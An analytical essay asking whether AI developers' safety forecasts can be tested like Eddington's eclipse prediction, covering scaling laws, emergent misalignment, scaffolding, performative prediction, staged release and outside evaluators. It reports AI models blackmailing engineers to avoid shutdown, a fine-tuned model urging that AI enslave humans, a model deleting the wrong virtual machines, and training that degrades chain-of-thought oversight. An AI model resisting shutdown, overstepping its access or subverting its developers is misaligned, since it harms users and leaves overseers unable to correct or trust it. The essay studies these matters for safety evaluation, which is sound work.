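OpenAI made the forecast partly to check its training system. If the loss had come out higher than forecast, the engineers would probably have looked for a bug before they doubted the law. A miss would therefore have left it unclear whether the law or the training system was at fault, as Duhem would have expected.

OpenAI also registered forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third easiest group, the published example, was very close to the actual result. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, larger models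 had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Ruan and colleagues wanted a law that would work across different companies' models without training any new ones. They took 77 public models and reduced their scores on standard benchmarks to three summary scores, S₁ to S₃, which captured about 97 per cent of the variation. They then predicted a model's accuracy on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

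accuracy = h / (1 + exp[−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + α)])

For each task, Ruan and colleagues fitted the five constants to weaker models and tested the curve on stronger ones. They chose tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For unscrambling words, they used 47 models for the fit and 30 for the test. For arithmetic, they cut the compute limit for the fitting group to a quarter of that level, because too many of the 47 models already did the sums almost perfectly. The curve predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did. They registered their formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, which was far larger than any model used for the fit. They report that the predictions held up.

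This was a fair test with a sensible baseline, but the formula can't predict what a model will do before the model is trained. It takes a trained model's scores on the standard benchmarks and converts them into an expected score on another test of ability. Neither the benchmarks nor that test measures whether the model will misuse the ability.

### The break in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the industry should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell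 by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If compute grew at a steady rate, a scaling law would predict the opposite, with each fall in loss smaller than the last. With an exponent of 0.05 and a starting loss of 1, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086. A floor on the loss makes the falls shrink faster still. To see how unusual the new rate is, assume a loss of 0.8 at the start of a year and no floor. A fall of 0.022 would then take about 1.7 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 about 77 times as much.

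But OpenAI's chart doesn't refute a law like the one it used for GPT-4. That law relates loss to compute for one way of training, while the chart relates loss to release date over several years of changing methods. A better method can improve a model as much as a large increase in compute. In 2022, for example, researchers found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this was equivalent to using between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model.

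Better data can matter even more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and data sets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave as much improvement as 12 times the compute, while better models gave as much as 3.7 times the compute. They compared benchmark scores rather than losses, because losses are hard to compare when the training data differ.

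The assumption of steady growth in compute may also have been wrong. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused compute at once. The delay and the catching up would explain why loss fell slowly before the break and quickly after it. This explanation is plausible and requires no new law, but it rests partly on outsiders' guesses about when each model was trained.

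The break does refute forecasts that simply extended the 2022–2025 trend line. Anyone who relied on such a forecast to decide when safeguards would be needed would have had much less time than expected.

If defenders of scaling laws explained away every surprise by saying that the methods had changed, the laws would no longer be falsifiable. They can avoid this by making narrower claims, for instance that a model trained by a stated method with a stated amount of compute will have a loss between 0.70 and 0.72. Even then, results from small models can be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help only large models. In his made-up example, a new design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times as large.

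There are also doubts about the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on little data and may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The size of the break also depends on how the lines are fitted. METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Techkoll adds that the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

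Comparing models from different companies is harder because loss is an average per token, and companies can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's values of −ln p add up to 96. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

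### From average loss to a particular harm

A developer who could forecast loss perfectly still wouldn't know how capable the finished model would be. Pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were nearly three years apart and OpenAI's models had learned to reason at length in that time.

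The same gap appears in models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on pretrained models with equal loss. Their capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent).

The link between loss and capability can also fail in the other direction. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two capability indexes to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long written answers, which loss does not measure.

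Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Eddington, by contrast, knew what to look for on his plates before he went to Príncipe. A developer who reaches a loss of 0.69 on schedule will have confirmed the forecast of loss but may still be testing for the wrong dangers. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports limits on loss anyway, partly on the grounds that there are already good reasons to slow down.

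A harmful behaviour can also be too rare to affect the average loss noticeably. Suppose one token in a million decides whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and the probability of refusing falls from 99.9 to 10 per cent. The loss on those tokens, −ln p, rises from 0.001 to 2.3, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.0000023, about a 10,000th of the yearly change in OpenAI's loss before 2026. OpenAI measures its loss on computer code, so such a token might never occur in the test data.

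### A result that surprised the experts

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

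The researchers also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The two sets of examples were the same size and had identical answers, so a formula based on the amount of compute or data would have predicted the same behaviour from both. The difference came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which no scaling law includes as a variable.

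A survey of experts before publication showed that the result was highly unexpected. The experts had no theory from which they could have derived it. Researchers have since proposed explanations, but until these predict something new, they only fit a result that was already known.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) identifies patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. The researchers measured how strongly a set of training examples would shift a model towards each pattern, and used this to predict, before training, which sets would produce the trait. Their method comes closer to describing a mechanism than a curve of loss against compute does, and a developer could use it to identify a bad data set. But the researchers had to name each trait before they could look for it, and they still needed experiments to learn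 how much a given shift would change behaviour.

The 2026 proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues about purely predictive AI systems is closer to Einstein's kind of argument, but nobody has measured what it assumes about training as precisely as astronomers have measured the mass of the Sun.

### Is a fitted curve enough for a safety decision?

One view is that a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a reliable forecast but not an explanation. OpenAI could not have derived the constants in its GPT-4 forecast from any deeper theory, yet the forecast worked over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Physicists understood Newton's theory very well, but it gave half the right deflection, so understanding a theory doesn't guarantee that its predictions are accurate.

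Others reply that only knowledge of the mechanism can show where a regularity will stop holding. The deflection formula 4GM/(c²b), for example, is an approximation that fails for light passing close to a black hole, and general relativity shows both where it fails and what to use instead. A scaling law does not show where it will stop holding or what should replace it.

The small Qwen models trained on harmful medical advice show the danger of extrapolation. With reasoning switched on, a straight line through the results for 25, 50 and 75 per cent harmful advice predicts that acceptable answers will fall by about 1.9 percentage points when all the advice is harmful. They actually fell by 12.1 points, and nothing in the first three results indicated that the damage would suddenly grow.

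Requiring a full theory would rule out almost every AI system, along with many medicines that doctors used safely for decades before anyone knew how they worked. But those doctors relied on experience with the same medicine at similar doses. The comparable case in AI is a new version trained by the same method on similar data, with slightly more compute, and tested for behaviour that earlier versions also showed. In that case, a fitted curve is reasonable evidence, provided it has already made accurate forecasts of the same kind and an error would not be catastrophic.

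A developer has much less reason to rely on the curve when it has changed the training method or when the harm has never occurred in earlier models. It then needs some independent reason to think that the old pattern will continue, though not a complete theory. For example, a developer that thinks insecure code is harmless in training as long as users have asked for it can predict the effect of a new data set, train a small model on it and check the prediction. Each success would support the explanation a little more, but the developer would still have to check whether it holds for the large model.

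## What changes when the thing measured depends on how it is used and who predicts it?

The Sun bends starlight by the same amount whichever telescope astronomers use and whatever they expect to find. But a model's rate of misbehaviour can change with the software around it, the people who use it and even the forecast of that rate. Some of these difficulties are familiar from 1919, when the astronomers also had an unsteady telescope and disputed results, but others had no counterpart then.

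### The same model in different software

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that may split up a task, give the model tools or have a second copy check the answer. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested whether the models avoided social bias, common misconceptions and flattery, and whether they refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

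| Set-up | What happens | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model works in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy criticises the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits up the question, separate copies answer the parts, and a final step combines them | 68.6% |

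The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average, but map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points. One likely reason is that most questions were multiple-choice, and the copies working on the parts usually didn't see the options. When Gringras gave the copies the options on 200 of the questions, four of the five models recovered 40 to 91 per cent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

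The averages also don't show the large differences between models. On the same questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same 220 questions, using five models:

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference in points |
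|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Except on questions about AI facts, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model resisted flattery most often, from GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version (57 per cent, against 42 for Opus) to Opus in the open-ended one (75 per cent, against 60 for GPT-5.2). A program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps don't show how much the models' behaviour differed.

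The two Sobral telescopes gave deflections of 0.93 and 1.98 arcseconds, an even larger proportional difference. Both measured the same deflection, so at least one result had to be wrong, whereas the two results for Opus can both be right because a customer who runs it in a map-reduce scaffold is using a different system from one who asks it questions directly.

The deflection of light also varies with the ray's distance from the Sun. Einstein's formula gives the deflection at any distance, but nobody has a formula that converts Opus's direct score into its score with map-reduce. This is a difference of degree. A developer can name a set-up in its claim and test the model in that set-up, although it can hardly test all the software its customers will build.

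### Rates that drift after release

ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour also changed while OpenAI kept the same model in service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the median variation within a model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

The comparison does not establish that a typical rate depends more on the week than on the model, because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) while the models were in use. Suppose a model encourages emotional reliance in 30 of every 100,000 replies until the company adds an instruction against it, and in 10 afterwards. This would appear in the comparison as a threefold variation within one deployment, even though a change to the product caused it. If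 the next model kept the instruction and also had a rate of 10, the change between models would look small. The researchers acknowledge that such updates confound the comparison.

Chance probably added to the variation too. The study sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over some seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. GPT-5.2's rate for graphic violence was 11.4 per 100,000, which works out to about three cases a week. Even if the true rate never changed, more than a quarter of weeks would have fewer than two cases or more than five.

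A forecast that is accurate soon after release may not stay accurate. OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts against two weeks of use, starting a week after release. The researchers warn that world events, the seasons and new tools can change what people ask for. A developer therefore has to repeat its test from time to time, and whenever it changes the system prompt.

The Sobral telescope went from sharp to blurred in two days, but the deflection of starlight stayed the same, and astronomers could measure it again in 1922. If a developer repeats its count of a model's behaviour after three months and gets a different answer, either the grader or the behaviour may have changed. The developer can check the grader by having it relabel a stored set of old conversations, much as Eddington checked his telescope on stars far from the Sun. Drift in the behaviour itself is a difference of degree from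 the eclipse test, since scientists often predict things that change, such as the tides.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so change the outcome. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) contrasts this with his view of the physical world, where predicting an event does not affect whether it happens.

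*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of predictions that affect outcomes. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it.

Suppose a company forecasts how many false reports its coding assistant will make per 10,000 sessions. The rate would be 60 if the company did nothing, but the higher the forecast, the more it spends on safeguards. If f is the forecast, then

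actual rate = 60 − f/2

| Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 30 |
| 30 | 45 |
| 45 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 40 |

The forecast of 60 correctly describes what would have happened without it, but it is twice the actual rate. If the company then uses each year's rate as the next year's forecast, the forecasts approach 40, the only forecast that is still correct after the company acts on it.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a forecast can always be found that comes true even after people respond to it, if the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Safety rules often cause such jumps. Suppose the company adds a strong filter only if the forecast is above 50, and the filter cuts the rate from 60 to 10. Any forecast above 50 then leads to a rate of 10, and any other forecast leads to 60, so no forecast can come true.

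Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They considered a model whose predictions change the data its developer later uses to retrain it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the predictions. If they respond strongly, it may not. For example, suppose a forecast of f produces an actual rate of 100 − 1.5f. A forecast of 60 then produces a rate of 10, and a new forecast of 10 produces a rate of 85.

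A stable model can still be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never count against it, even if another model would do better once deployed. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a famous case from finance, in which traders adopted a formula for pricing options and their trading moved prices towards its predictions. The formula's later accuracy was therefore weak evidence that it had described the market before anyone used it.

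In 1919 the prediction could have influenced the astronomers, who knew what figure Einstein expected, but it could not influence the starlight. A developer's forecast, however, could change how people use the model, and so change the count it predicts. The developer could avoid this by sealing the forecast until the count is finished, but then nobody could use it to decide whether to release the model. The effect may be small. For example, ChatGPT's users are unlikely to have reacted much to OpenAI's forecast for graphic violence.

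### Training against the test

Developers can also change a model so that it passes a particular test. Anthropic found that its models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* describes several attempts to train this out, which the company judged by the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

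Training on good behaviour in very similar scenarios lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the training examples lowered it to 3 per cent. Anthropic then got the same improvement from much less data of a different kind, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader assessment.

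The last result is the most reassuring, because the training examples didn't resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on examples that did, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. In a longer account of the research, Anthropic calls training close to the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

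A developer can make this mistake unintentionally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training can affect behaviour the developer meant to keep for testing, which can make the evaluations badly misleading. ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) Astronomers don't face this risk, because they can't make the seven stars on a photographic plate shift by the right amount while other stars shift differently.

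Even published warnings about AI may affect later models, which learn from text that includes them. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports that the company blames fictional stories online. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the general idea by training four versions of a small model from scratch. They then asked each version to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. The table gives the share of bad choices:

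| Text about AI in the training data | Situations like those in the added text | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that warnings about AI are self-fulfilling is mixed. Removing text about AI from the training data helped, but adding text about AI behaving badly had only a small effect, and none in situations the added text didn't cover. After the further training that developers normally do, the model given extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The model given good examples kept its advantage. With a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

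### Forecasts that nobody checks

OpenAI's method compares a forecast with real use only if the company releases the model, so if a forecast is worrying enough to stop the release, nobody learns whether it was right.

Releasing only the models with low forecasts can distort a forecaster's record. Imagine ten models that would each misbehave in 50 of every 100,000 replies. The forecasts are 30 for five of them and 70 for the other five, so the errors cancel out. The company releases only models with a forecast below 60. It then finds that all five released models misbehave more than forecast, and may conclude that its method is always too optimistic. It never discovers that the five models it held back were just as safe.

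Developers can also prevent the outcome they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a disease so that doctors can prevent it. If treatment works, the patient stays well and the prediction looks wrong. Similarly, a developer that forecasts many harmful replies may add a filter and then find few. To check the original forecast, it can count the harmful replies that the filter blocks as well as those that reach users.

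A forecast can also come true because the developer made it come true. Eddington had no way to change how much the Sun bent starlight, but a company that has promised 12 false reports per 10,000 sessions can keep adjusting its safeguards until it gets 12. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Users benefit if the promised rate is low, but the match doesn't show that the company could have predicted how the model would behave without the adjustments.

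Users and attackers adapt too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks as a form of performative prediction, because attackers change their inputs in response to what the model does. A low rate of harmful replies may therefore rise once people learn which requests produce them.

### When the failed prediction is the harm

Einstein's 1911 prediction was half the right size, but the error hurt nobody in the four years before he corrected it. If the coding assistant makes 122 false reports in a sample of 50,000 sessions, its developer's safety claim has failed, and people have already received those reports. If customers ran five million sessions that month, they probably received about 12,000 false reports in all.

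Popper wanted scientists to try hard to refute their theories. Developers can try to refute a safety claim harmlessly in a simulation, but a test in real use refutes it only when something goes wrong. Failed predictions in astronomy don't cause this kind of harm, but in medicine patients may be injured when a prediction about a drug's safety fails.

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. Physicists who doubted the 1919 result could wait for the 1922 eclipse, but governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be seriously harmed in the meantime.

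### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the damage by giving a model to a small group first and releasing it more widely only if the results don't refute the claim. Suppose the coding assistant's claimed limit is 20 false reports in 10,000 sessions, but the true rate is 60. In a first stage of 5,000 sessions, the limit allows for 10 false reports on average, and 19 or more would refute the claim at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The assistant would make about 30, with a 99 per cent chance of making at least 19. If the developer instead released it for five million sessions at once, users would receive about 30,000 false reports.

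Staged release also shows how people respond to the new model, which replaying old conversations can't show. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic explain that a developer usually doesn't know this response beforehand and has to learn it from several deployments.

But the first users may not be typical. Volunteers who sign up for an early version may be more careful than later customers, and attackers may wait until they can get access easily. If the developer changes the model between stages, it needs a new forecast for the next stage. Even a small first stage can cause damage, as when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines inside OpenAI.

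Staging is least useful for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in a million sessions has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in a first stage of 5,000 sessions and a 39 per cent chance in a later stage of 500,000, so it will probably appear only when the model is already in wide use. That may be acceptable if the failure is a false report about a software test, but if it is usable instructions for a nerve agent, the first case may be the disaster the test was meant to prevent.

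A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it can first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only after its claims about the model have held up there.

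## Who should check the prediction, and what should follow if it fails?

A staged release protects people only if the developer stops when a stage goes badly. By then the developer may have customers waiting and a rival's release to match, and it can usually find a reason to dismiss the bad result.

Popper called this kind of rescue a "conventionalist stratagem". He also wrote that astrologers avoided needing one by making their prophecies so vague that hardly any event could contradict them. A developer can likewise make a vague safety claim, or make a precise one and reinterpret it after it fails.

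### Three ways to rescue a safety claim

Suppose the imaginary coding assistant makes 130 false reports in its sample of 50,000 sessions. The developer had claimed a rate of at most 20 in 10,000 and agreed that 122 or more false reports would refute this. It had also promised to go back to the previous version if that happened. It could now change any of three things:

| Change | What the developer announces | Effect |
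|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A limit of 30 in 10,000 is more realistic for large projects | At the new limit, 150 false reports would be normal, so 130 looks acceptable |
| Grader | A report isn't false if some of the tests did run | The count falls from 130 to 80, which supports the claim |
| Response | The company will monitor the problem closely | The claim has failed, but customers keep the faulty version |

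Any of these changes could be honest. For example, OpenAI's graders did mislabel some translations as hate. But the developer should have evidence for the change that doesn't depend on the result, as the astronomers at Sobral did when they noted the blurred images before anyone had measured a deflection.

It should also publish the result under the old rule and apply the new grader to the previous version. That version made 90 false reports under the old instructions. If the new instructions reduce that count in the same proportion, to about 55, the new version still makes 44 per cent more false reports than the old one.

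### A dispute about a factor of two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

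METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports as around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. One index of capability gave 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.8.

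A threshold of a twofold speed-up is hard to enforce unless the developer also specifies the index, the comparison period and whether to count only the part of the speed-up that AI caused. But Anthropic had at least named a number, so METR could dispute it in public.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He would still like them to honour thresholds even when the model seems harmless. Otherwise, a threshold adds little to the company's judgement at the time.

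### What developers have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

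The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. Ten of the twelve did reasonably well at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but much worse at saying what would make them decide against it. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when they discussed a pause. Popper criticised astrologers for making predictions too vague to be refuted, and commitments worded this way are similarly hard to break.

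Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | The company "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind | A warning level for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | The same level without the number or the dates |
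| Google DeepMind | No mention of competitors' risks | The company may compare its risks with those of competitors when deciding on a release |

Stelling and colleagues grant that a company may revise a promise because it has learned the original was poor. But neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom. If Anthropic had deleted its factor of two in the same way, METR would have had nothing definite to dispute.

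The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, three of its writers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five safety frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk would be acceptable after all precautions were taken, and none described how to estimate the probability of a disaster.

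Collman and colleagues also object to the companies' wording. Google DeepMind, for example, writes about precautions for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they would insert "we assess to" before "pose". Testers can miss a capability that a model has, but a company that leaves out those words treats its own test result as a fact about the model.

Collman and colleagues take another example from Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat. In the same document, the company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the risk well enough. They argue that a poorly understood risk still needs an estimate, but a more uncertain one.

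Collman and colleagues accept that any number would be a guess, as a company might object, but critics can challenge a guess, and the company can revise it as it learns more. Collman and colleagues point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

They are right to ask for numbers, whether or not one shares their view that disaster is the most likely outcome of superintelligence. But a probability for catastrophe alone would be almost impossible to check, since even a critic who thought the risk ten times as high would expect most years to pass without a catastrophe. So the company would also have to forecast more frequent events, such as how often its monitors will catch a model trying to get around a restriction.

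### Dropping the promise to pause

For several years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the clearest example of a response fixed in advance. Under the policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause development until it could provide them. In an early version, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed that promise by March 2025.

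In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. In their updated assessment, Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining this change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic had already argued against acting alone in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that if competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and it might lower its own requirements. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage.

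Critics fear that if every company measures itself against the others, all of them can lower their standards together. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

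Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little to reduce the total risk, and a company can still slow down without a rule that forces it to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training that autumn to improve safety. But without the promise, outsiders could no longer say in advance which test result would stop Anthropic. The company could have kept this predictability by making the promise conditional, for instance by naming the competitors that had to agree and the result that would then oblige all of them to pause.

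### Who can check

Four kinds of outside checker now exist or will soon. None of them needs a numerical forecast from the developer before starting work:

| Checker | Does the developer have to give a numerical forecast first? | Does a missed forecast have a fixed consequence? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | No | No, but METR can publish what it finds |
| Four assessors, at OpenAI | No, though one will test four stated claims | No, but the assessors can publish |
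| Auditors promised to the White House | The companies have announced no such duty | They have announced none |
| European Commission | No | No, but it can punish breaches of the AI Act |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. The company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does, without publishing details that attackers or competitors could use. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

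METR did its first large assessment under a looser rule, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

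Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's authority also lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. The November review is some evidence against the worry about social ties, since METR openly disagreed with the company about its threshold, but it doesn't address METR's lack of independent authority. METR can only publish, while a bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers.

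OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four groups in November 2026. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

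Apollo Research has the task most like the 1919 test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will assess:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect this.

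A single clear attempt would refute the third claim. To make the others testable, OpenAI would have to say how strong the tests must be, or what share of such reasoning it expects to detect.

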